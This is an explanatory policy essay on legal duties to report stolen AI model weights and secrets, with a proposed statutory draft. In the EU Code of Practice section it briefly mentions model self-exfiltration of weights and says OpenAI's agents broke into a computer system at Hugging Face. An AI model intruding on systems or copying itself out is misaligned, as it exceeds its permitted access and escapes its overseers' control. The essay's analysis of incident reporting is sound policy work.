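The EU has the only AI rules that mention stolen weights without requiring an injury. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list theft of weights.

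The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the reporting deadlines in Measure 9.3. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The measure explicitly lists the exfiltration of weights as a cybersecurity breach.

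The five days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, instead counts the five days from the breach itself, a deadline the company could not meet if it discovered the theft months later. In the example, the lab would have until 6 December to report. It would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

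#### Whether an outsider's theft counts

The deadline in Measure 9.3 applies if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, directly or indirectly. This wording fits a model that breaks into a computer system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If outsiders steal the weights, the model has done nothing to cause the breach, so a lab could argue that the measure does not apply.

The measure seems more likely to cover both a model that copies itself out and a person who copies it, because it refers to "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, with "self" in brackets. If the drafters had wanted to include only the model's own actions, they could have written "self-exfiltration". The lab might argue that the broader word is there for an attacker who uses the lab's model to steal weights, but that would be a strange case to single out. The same chapter commits companies to protecting their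 weights from theft, so it would be surprising if they did not have to report a successful one.

Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious lab should assume it has five days to report.

A second doubt arises because the model is unreleased. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. But the Code commits its signatories to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. A lab that had signed the Code would therefore have promised to report the theft, but the Commission might struggle to fine it for breaking that promise.

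#### Who has signed, and what happens if they don't report

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 9.3. Meta refused to sign. It still has to report serious incidents without undue delay under the Act, but it has not accepted the five-day deadline.

Missing the deadline is not automatically illegal, even for companies that have signed the Code, because they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission was to begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. From then, it could demand information, get access to models, order a recall, or fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,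 whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a lab for failing to report an incident. Labs do report incidents, as OpenAI did about the German wiki, but a report of stolen weights could stay confidential.

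### Reports to investors

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K has required companies with shares on a US stock exchange to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, whether or not it involves personal data or injury. Unlike the reports to state agencies, the form is public. The definition of an incident includes unauthorised events that endanger the confidentiality of any information on the company's systems, so a theft of weights counts as an incident.

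The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the theft. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". If the lab in the example decided on Tuesday 1 December, it would have to file by Monday 7 December. If it needed three weeks to find out what the hackers had taken, it could probably wait that long to decide.

An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. Training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost almost $200 million, or about 0.05% of that, and even a model that cost ten times as much would amount to only 0.5%. But besides the numbers, companies have to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitive position. A rival state with a copy of Google's next model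 could affect all three.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are listed companies and must file these reports. Private companies do not file them, and OpenAI was still preparing a share listing in August 2026. A listing would make a big difference, because investors in a company that depends on its models would almost certainly want to know that a foreign state had copied the best one. A private lab still must not mislead the people who buy its shares, so it could have to tell those investors about a theft just before a funding round.

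A listed company that keeps a private lab's weights in its data centres may have to decide whether a break-in is material to its own investors. Microsoft, for example, would have to decide this if hackers broke into its systems to reach OpenAI's weights.

Even when Item 1.05 applies, the public may learn little. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. It might disclose the theft of "certain intellectual property" without mentioning weights. The US attorney general can also delay the filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and a theft by a foreign state is a likely case for a delay. Delays can total 120 days, or longer with the SEC's agreement.

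### Federal incident reporting and government contracts

A broader federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to May 2026, but the rule does not appear to have been in force in early December.

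Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, the lab in the example would probably have to report. Information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors, and the proposal covers most companies in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. A substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems counts as a substantial incident, even if no one is injured and no personal data is stolen. The report would be confidential, but CISA could warn other labs. CISA may have narrowed the definitions since 2024, so this conclusion is tentative.

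President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the models' weights and how the weights were secured. It did not specifically require them to report thefts, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

#### Duties that come with government work

A lab's contracts may also require it to report incidents. The US defence department's standard clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information or a system that holds it. Cloud services approved for federal use have to report some incidents within an hour. Neither duty would normally apply to the theft of a commercial model from a separate research cluster. But if the hackers also reached a system with government data, the lab would have to report the intrusion, and the investigation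 might reveal the theft.

The defence department's 2025 contracts with the labs may contain other terms. At least OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that does not automatically include the standard clauses. The parties can therefore agree on their own rules for stolen weights, but the public cannot tell whether they have.

An old rule about espionage fits the example best. A company with a facility clearance, which lets it work with classified information, must promptly report to the FBI any information about "actual, probable or possible espionage" at any of its locations, even if the spies took nothing classified. If the lab had such a clearance and suspected a foreign state, it would probably have to report the theft.

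A lab could get around this in two ways. It may hold the clearance through a subsidiary that does its government work, and argue that the research cluster is not one of the subsidiary's locations. Or it may believe that the thief is an ordinary criminal, as OpenAI believed about the hacker in 2023. The word "possible" weakens the second excuse, because the lab doesn't need to be sure that a state was involved.

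### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures do not include a commitment to report stolen weights. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could include one, but a lab that broke it would not necessarily break the law, because the commitments are voluntary.

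### The example under each law

The table covers a case in which the lab has confirmed the theft and suspects a foreign state was responsible. The trigger is the event or level of knowledge that starts the duty to report.

| Law or rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Someone acquires listed kinds of personal data | The people affected, and often the state | Varies; 30 days in California | No report |
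| GDPR | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | No report, unless the model itself contains personal data |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | No report |
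| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No report |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | A serious cybersecurity breach that involves the company's model | EU AI Office | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Probably a report, if the lab has signed |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company decides that an incident is material | The public, through the SEC | 4 business days from that decision | A public report, if the lab is listed and the theft is material |
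| CIRCIA, once its final rule is in force | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | CISA | 72 hours | Probably a report under the 2024 proposal, but none until the rule takes effect |
| Standard defence contract clause | An incident affecting protected defence information or a system that holds it | Defence department | 72 hours from discovery | No report, unless the hackers also reached such a system |
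| Rule for companies with a facility clearance | Information about actual, probable or possible espionage | FBI | Promptly | Probably a report, if the lab has a clearance |
| White House accord | None known | None known | None known | No known commitment to report |

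## Writing a duty to report stolen weights and secrets

None of the US state laws requires a lab to report a foreign state's quiet theft of its best model, so a legislator who wants such reports has to write a new duty. The legislator first has to decide what the reports are for. *Optimizing Breach Notification* (2020) identifies four possible aims of breach notification laws: making companies improve their security in advance, limiting harm to victims after a breach, informing regulators, and giving the people affected more control over what happens next. A rule that serves one aim can undermine another. Making every report public, for example, gives companies more reason to protect their data but also more reason to hide a breach from the regulator.

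For stolen weights, the most important aim is probably to inform the government, because members of the public can do little with the news. Nobody can cancel a stolen model the way they can cancel a card after its number leaks.

### Whether reporting laws have worked

Nobody has yet measured the effect of a duty to report stolen weights, so the evidence comes from laws on disclosing breaches of personal data. The main study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), relies on US states having adopted their laws at different times. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one.

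The researchers obtained monthly counts of the identity theft complaints victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and grouped them by state and half-year, which gave 800 observations. They compared the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

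A 6.1% reduction in identity thefts caused by breaches would lower the total by only about 2%, because breaches caused at most about 35% of the thefts with a known source. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that a 2008 version of the study found no statistically significant effect, so the result also seems to depend on the data and the method. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of victims could not say how a thief got their details.

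Breach laws can help people protect themselves by warning them, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send a warning. Only the second effect would apply directly to model weights, although a warning to other labs could serve some of the same purpose as a warning to customers. Romanosky and colleagues did not simply count breaches, because companies start reporting them when a law forces them to, so the count rises even if the true number falls. A duty to report stolen weights would also raise the count, which might look like a wave of thefts in the first years.

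Later research suggests that the details of a law matter. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) used breach records from 2005 to 2016 and found that policies making a breach more expensive for a company reduced its later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. But researchers can count only known breaches, so part of that reduction may come from companies hiding them better. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a project that compares laws by whether regulators also receive a report, who can enforce the duty, and how likely harm must be before the duty applies.

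Many companies probably don't comply with breach notification laws. According to *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, a 2013 study from Delft University of Technology, fewer than 0.05% of US companies notified anyone of a breach over eight years. In a British survey, 88% of companies said they had suffered data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most US companies are tiny and the survey probably covered larger ones, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. The Delft study found that enforced sanctions make companies comply, and that fear for their reputation is a major reason they don't. *Defending Our Data* (2016) argues that notification laws are unlikely to improve security enough, and that companies need clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable protection.

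### Why a duty needs audits

Most breach laws send the report to customers. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, studied laws that send it to an authority instead, which is closer to what a lab would face. Laube and Böhme (2016) is the journal version. Their model has a regulator and two identical companies whose systems are connected:

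1. Each company decides how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.
2. A breach at one company can spread to the other.
3. A company that suffers a breach notices it 80% of the time.
4. If it notices, it chooses whether to report. Reporting costs it D, which includes paperwork and damage to its reputation.
5. The authority uses the reports to advise other companies, so that breaches spread less easily.
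6. The regulator audits a share *a* of the companies that reported nothing. An audit always finds a breach if there was one, and the company then pays D anyway, plus a fine S.

A company that reports pays D, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay a × (D + S). It therefore reports only if

a ≥ D / (D + S)

A company would decide whether to stay silent by the same rule if a journalist, rather than an auditor, might reveal the theft. If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of the companies. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so a law that covered them all would require over 40,000 audits. Without audits, no fine in the model is high enough to make a company report.

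Audits are much more practical for AI, because there are perhaps ten frontier labs and a regulator could have all of them audited every year. But the assumption that an audit finds every breach is unrealistic for a skilled theft of weights. If an audit finds only a share *d* of hidden thefts, the condition becomes

a × d ≥ D / (D + S)

If auditors check every lab each year and have a 20% chance of finding a hidden theft, the fine for hiding one must be at least four times the cost of reporting it. If a confidential report costs a lab $20 million in lawyers, staff time and answering questions, a fine of $80 million would be enough. Companies that disclosed attacks themselves lost an average of 0.72% of their value. If a report became public at once and a lab worth $500 billion lost the same share, the fine would have to be $14.4 billion. Lowering the cost of reporting therefore achieves more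 than any fine a legislature is likely to pass.

In the model, an audit cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. This gives companies a reason to look for breaches, but it is unfair to those that honestly missed one. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which companies under such a duty spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, though the balance can shift with how the regulator enforces the law. Extra spending on detection might be less wasteful for a lab than for most companies, because a missed theft of weights does so much harm, but it would still be a mistake if the money came from prevention.

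Laube and Böhme conclude that a duty to report breaches is most worthwhile when breaches spread easily, reporting costs companies little, companies detect breaches well, and the authority can turn reports into useful advice. The first condition probably holds for labs, since a state that robs one lab is likely to try the same methods on others. The last condition is uncertain for any industry, and they say no empirical evidence supports optimistic assumptions about it.

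### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it on their work, cybersecurity measures and safety test results, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The government would have learned how labs protect their weights, but not necessarily when that protection failed. The proposal stemmed from President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

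*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), by Ortega, borrows from the rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe, and would then have to report any event that weakened one of its claims. If a lab had claimed that outsiders could not reach the weights, it would have to report a theft. This avoids the need for a fixed list of incidents, which would soon become outdated. But a lab that made vague claims would have little to report, and a case written for a model's release would not cover an unreleased model.

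Daniel Ho of Stanford University has urged lawmakers to combine tests before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal covers this only partly, through yearly updates to Congress.

Several proposals in 2026 dropped the requirement that someone be hurt. One, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, defines a critical safety incident without requiring actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Two bills introduced that summer are more detailed. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). Four weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte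 and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they had developed from the discussion draft (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Which events involving weights count | Unauthorised access, theft, and attempts with a credible prospect of success | Unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration |
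| Algorithmic secrets | Not listed | Not listed |
| When the clock starts | When the lab knows or reasonably believes it happened | When the lab has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and any state attorney general who opts in |
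| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require incident reports. None of these bills is law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that each of these three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

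The labs have proposed less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since promised one for incidents involving its agents. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers threats that involve unauthorised access to models, but under it the labs share information with each other, not with the government.

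### What should start the clock

A law can start the reporting period when a lab has proof of a theft, when it reasonably believes one happened, or when someone has only attempted one. Requiring proof leads to few false reports. But an investigation can take months, and if logs are missing, the lab may never find proof. A lab could also delay its report by investigating slowly.

Requiring a report on reasonable belief leads to earlier reports but more false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm costs the lab and the agency $100,000 in wasted work, and that an early report of a real theft saves other labs and the government $1 million. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above 9% (0.1 / 1.1), although at that level ten out of eleven reports would be wrong. Courts would probably require a higher chance before calling a belief reasonable.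 A drafter could remove the doubt by writing a threshold into the law, such as one chance in four.

Early reports are often wrong even when the theft is real, as the labs' own first accounts of recent incidents were, so reporting rules should allow for corrections. The AI Incident Reporting Act directs the Commerce Department to design its rules for incomplete facts and to accept further reports as more becomes known. A lab should face no penalty for an honest report that proves mistaken.

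It is harder to decide which attempted thefts labs should have to report. Attackers constantly probe large companies, and reports on every suspicious email would overwhelm the agency. But other labs can learn what to look for from an attempt that nearly succeeded, and reporting it does the victim little harm because nothing was stolen. Moran's bill therefore covers attempts only if they had a credible prospect of obtaining the weights or were serious near misses that failed through luck rather than because of the lab's own safeguards.

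The law also has to define whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, two teams at OpenAI each had only some of the warning signs. If the period starts only when executives learn of a theft, a lab benefits when its staff are slow to tell them. It should start when the lab's security staff and contractors have enough information between them to recognize a theft.

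### Whether stolen secrets count

Algorithmic secrets can stay useful to a thief for longer than weights, which is the strongest reason for a reporting duty to cover them. But they are hard to define. RAND's definition covers know-how that "materially" improves AI systems, yet a lab may have hundreds of pieces of know-how that might qualify, and two of its engineers could disagree about most of them. If a law also treated every researcher's move to a rival as a possible theft, it would punish ordinary career moves and produce reports about people who had done nothing wrong.

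A register of the methods each lab considers most valuable would solve part of the problem. It might list, for instance, those that would let a competent rival match the lab's results with at least 10% less computing. The duty to report would cover the theft of documents or code that describe a listed method, but not knowledge that an employee remembers. Full descriptions would show a spy exactly what to steal, so the register should contain only short titles and stay on the lab's premises.

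A lab could keep its register short to avoid having to report thefts. An auditor could check for this by comparing the register with the projects to which the lab restricts access most tightly. A lab that sued over a stolen method it had never listed would also have to explain why it left the method out.

### Who should hear about a theft

A security agency such as the FBI or CISA knows how to trace intruders, while an AI regulator is better able to judge what the stolen model can do. If a lab has to report to both, and to several states as well, its staff will be filling in forms during the first days of an emergency. It makes more sense for the lab to report to one agency, which forwards the report to the others the same day.

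Each additional person who reads a theft report makes a leak more likely, and a collection of reports about which labs were robbed, and how, would be a target for spies. Both bills protect the reports fairly poorly. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to tell ten leaders of Congress about every report, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent and otherwise within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act restricts access within the department to people who need to know, but it would also let every state attorney general opt in to receive the reports. It would be safer to keep the first report short and leave technical evidence at the lab, where investigators can inspect it.

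Other labs need to know the intruder's methods but not the victim's name, although with only about ten labs they may guess the name. Labs may also worry that sharing security information breaks competition law. Partly for that reason, Schiff, Senator Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill in July that would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026)).

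Public disclosure is the most contentious choice. An early announcement alerts the thief, but permanent secrecy would leave investors, customers and potential victims unaware of the risk and let officials hide their failure to act. A fixed delay would balance these interests if the police could extend it for an active investigation, but not indefinitely. The SEC's rule for listed companies is a useful precedent because its national security delays normally end after 120 days.

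An agency that receives these reports also needs people who understand them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, notes that the July FRONTIER Act gives its new office no money and no power to investigate. The agency needs a firm legal basis too. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated a breach at Microsoft well, but it existed only under an executive order, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was studying another breach. New York's law handles funding better, by charging large developers fees that fund the office supervising them, as MultiState explains. If ten labs paid $3 million a year each, an agency could employ about 100 people at a full cost of $300,000 per person. Recruiting them would be difficult because the labs would be competing for the same specialists.

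### A duty that rewards not looking

If a lab must report only what it knows or reasonably believes, it can avoid the duty by not looking for thefts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and that better monitoring would raise its chance of noticing by 50 percentage points. If a confidential report costs the lab $20 million, the monitoring adds $1 million a year to its expected costs (0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million). If the report becomes public and the lab loses $3.6 billion, the monitoring adds $180 million a year. A lab also gains from catching thieves because it can stop the next theft, but a badly designed duty could still make its detection worse.

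Requiring labs to search for thefts is fairer than penalising them for any theft they should have noticed. Such a penalty would remove the advantage of ignorance, but officials would judge each case with hindsight, when the decisive log entry among millions looks obvious. The law can set out four search tasks, and the costs given below are rough estimates at assumed prices.

| Task | Assumptions | Estimated cost |
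|---|---|---|
| Keep access and traffic logs for two years | 1 TB of logs a day, $20 per TB per month | $175,000 a year |
| Stage thefts without warning the security team | Ten drills a year, each with four testers for 30 days at $2,500 a day | $3 million a year |
| Hire outside auditors | Ten auditors for 60 days at $2,500 a day | $1.5 million a year |
| Preserve evidence after a serious alert | 100 servers with eight chips each, idle for two weeks at $3 per chip per hour | $800,000 per alert |

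With one serious alert a year, this comes to about $5.5 million, less than 3% of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. The expense is therefore not a strong objection for a large lab, but each task also has drawbacks that the table doesn't include.

The logs should go back two years because 587 days passed between Linwei Ding's first upload and Google's discovery of it. Storing the logs is cheap, but having people or AI systems read them will cost far more. The law should not require labs to keep every customer conversation for that long. Doing so would help tools that replay a model's answers, but it would also create a serious privacy risk and give thieves more to steal.

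Drills are the only one of the four that measures whether a lab would notice a theft. The testers should take decoy files so that a mistake can't cause a real leak. They will still learn how to rob the lab, so the lab has to vet them as strictly as it vets its most trusted staff. Publishing each lab's score would help attackers pick the weakest lab, which is a reason to give the results only to the regulator.

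Auditors present a similar risk because they need broad access. The FRONTIER Act would let a lab restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises. The Act's yearly audit checks whether the lab followed its own safety framework, so a lab could pass without anyone having searched for a theft. The law should require auditors to sample unusual accesses to the weights and investigate each one until they can explain it.

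The duty to preserve evidence should begin with the first serious alert, before anyone knows whether it is real. Otherwise, routine deletion after 90 days can destroy the evidence. A lab can limit the disruption by copying the affected machines' memory and disks, then returning the machines to service within hours.

### Protecting those who report, and punishing those who don't

Protecting reports lowers D, what a lab loses by reporting. Moran's bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against the lab in court and exempt the report from freedom of information requests. Governments could not use the information to regulate the lab or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to counter a risk to national security or public safety. The lab would still be liable for careless security if the evidence came from elsewhere. This limit is sensible because full immunity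 would let a lab escape liability for its negligence by reporting it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends aviation as a model. Pilots and others who promptly report a near miss are almost never disciplined, and a separate agency with the power to demand documents investigates crashes. The FRONTIER Act's July text includes neither protection for prompt reporting nor a separate investigator with that power, but Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department inspect records and summon witnesses.

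Employees who report a theft also need protection from retaliation. The July FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public file a confidential report, but unlike the earlier discussion draft, which had extensive protections, it would not protect an employee who is fired for filing one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes this gap harder to defend, whatever the reason for the dismissals. California's protection covers only certain safety staff, so a database administrator who notices a theft might not qualify.

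Because the fines accrue daily, a lab that hid a theft for a year could owe up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under Moran's bill, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. If a confidential report costs $20 million and auditors find a fifth of hidden thefts, as in the earlier example, the necessary $80 million would accumulate in 80 days under the FRONTIER Act and 40 under Moran's bill. These are maximum fines, and officials might impose far less.

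No realistic fine can outweigh the several billion dollars a lab could lose by making a theft public. Requiring a senior executive to sign a yearly statement might be enough to make the lab disclose it, because a false statement would be a crime. Joseph Sullivan's conviction over the Uber breach doesn't cover executives who merely keep quiet. If executives had to confirm each year that their lab had searched for thefts and reported all it had reason to suspect, they could no longer hide a theft just by saying nothing.

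### A draft in plain words

A duty built from these choices could say the following.

1. Who must report: any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or is training one that it expects to pass that amount. All checkpoints count. A cloud provider or contractor that suspects a theft must tell the lab within 24 hours.
2. Trigger: the lab's staff and contractors together have facts that suggest at least a one-in-four chance that someone copied unreleased or closed weights, or gained the access needed to copy them. Attempts count if they came close to succeeding. No one has to be hurt.
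3. First report: within 72 hours, the lab tells the AI regulator in confidence which model is involved, what it has seen, when it happened, whether the intruder may still be inside, and whom it suspects. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer. The regulator tells the FBI and CISA the same day.
4. Later reports: the lab sends important news within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days of the first report. The full account covers the cause, the gaps in its logs and the stolen model's dangerous abilities. Updates follow every 30 days until the regulator closes the case.
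5. Warning to other labs: within seven days, the regulator describes the intruder's methods to them without naming the victim.
6. Public disclosure: 90 days after the first report, the lab announces the theft if the regulator considers it more likely than not that someone took the weights. The regulator can postpone this by 60 days at a time for a live investigation, giving written reasons, but for no more than a year in total.
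7. Algorithmic secrets: the lab reports the theft of documents or code describing a method on its register within 14 days. The regulator publishes only a yearly count.
8. Searching: the lab keeps logs for two years, preserves evidence after every serious alert, and pays for yearly audits and unannounced drills.
9. Protection: nobody may use a report against the lab that made it, except to enforce this duty or prevent further harm. Any employee or contractor may go to the regulator, and no contract can forbid it.
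10. Penalties: up to $2 million for each day of delay. A senior executive signs a yearly statement that the lab searched and reported, and commits a crime by knowingly signing a false one.

The draft's weakest point is that reports stay confidential for only 90 days. A lab that knows its report will then become public has much the same reason to keep quiet as one that must announce the theft at once. The compulsory searches, the executive's signature and the protection for employees are meant to offset this. Labs may also lose less from disclosure than they fear, judging by the share prices of companies that disclosed attacks themselves. But a legislator who cares only about informing the government could reasonably leave out the sixth rule.

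That rule relies on the regulator's judgement because a lab could otherwise prevent disclosure by never confirming the theft. The regulator will sometimes be wrong and force a lab to announce a theft that did not happen, so the lab should be able to appeal before the 90 days end.

#### A foreign state copies an unreleased model

In the earlier example, a lab confirms on 1 December 2026 that a foreign state's hackers have copied its unreleased model. Suppose the lab had its first good evidence on Friday 20 November, when an analyst found that a research server had sent 900 GB to an unknown address. Together with a strange login that a colleague had noticed, the transfer makes a theft at least 25% likely.

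The lab has to report by Monday 23 November, and the FBI and CISA hear about it that day. By 30 November, a day before the victim is sure its weights were stolen, the regulator has told other labs to look for the same login method. The lab reports its confirmation by 4 December and sends the full account by 23 December. Under current rules, the earliest fixed deadline for telling a regulator would probably be 6 December, and it would apply only if the lab had signed the EU's code of practice.

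The public announcement is due on 21 February 2027. If the FBI is watching a server that the hackers still use, the regulator can postpone the announcement to 22 April, and then again, but not beyond 21 February 2028. The announcement would name the model the hackers copied and describe the risks it creates, but not how they got in.

If the analyst had missed the transfer, the first six rules would have had no effect. Two years of records would still give an audit or a later search of the logs a fair chance of finding the theft, though a hacker who had erased the records could prevent this.

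#### A researcher takes notes to a rival

Suppose a researcher who is about to join a competitor uploads 60 pages of notes to a personal account on 1 March 2027. Most of the notes are routine, but two pages describe a training method listed on the lab's register. An alert on 4 March leads the lab to the upload, and on 8 March an engineer recognises the method. The lab has until 22 March to report.

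The researcher says the upload was a backup and deletes it while the lab's lawyers watch. The lab should still report the upload, because deleting one copy proves little about whether others exist, as Google learned from Linwei Ding. The logs go back two years, so the lab can check the researcher's earlier uploads before it sends the report.

The report gives the method's title and estimated value but does not explain how the method works. It does not have to name the researcher unless the lab asks the police to act. There is no public announcement, which protects both the secret and a person who may have made an honest mistake.

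If the notes had not included the two pages, the lab would have had nothing to report. The same would be true if the researcher had uploaded nothing and remembered the method, even though the rival might have learned just as much.
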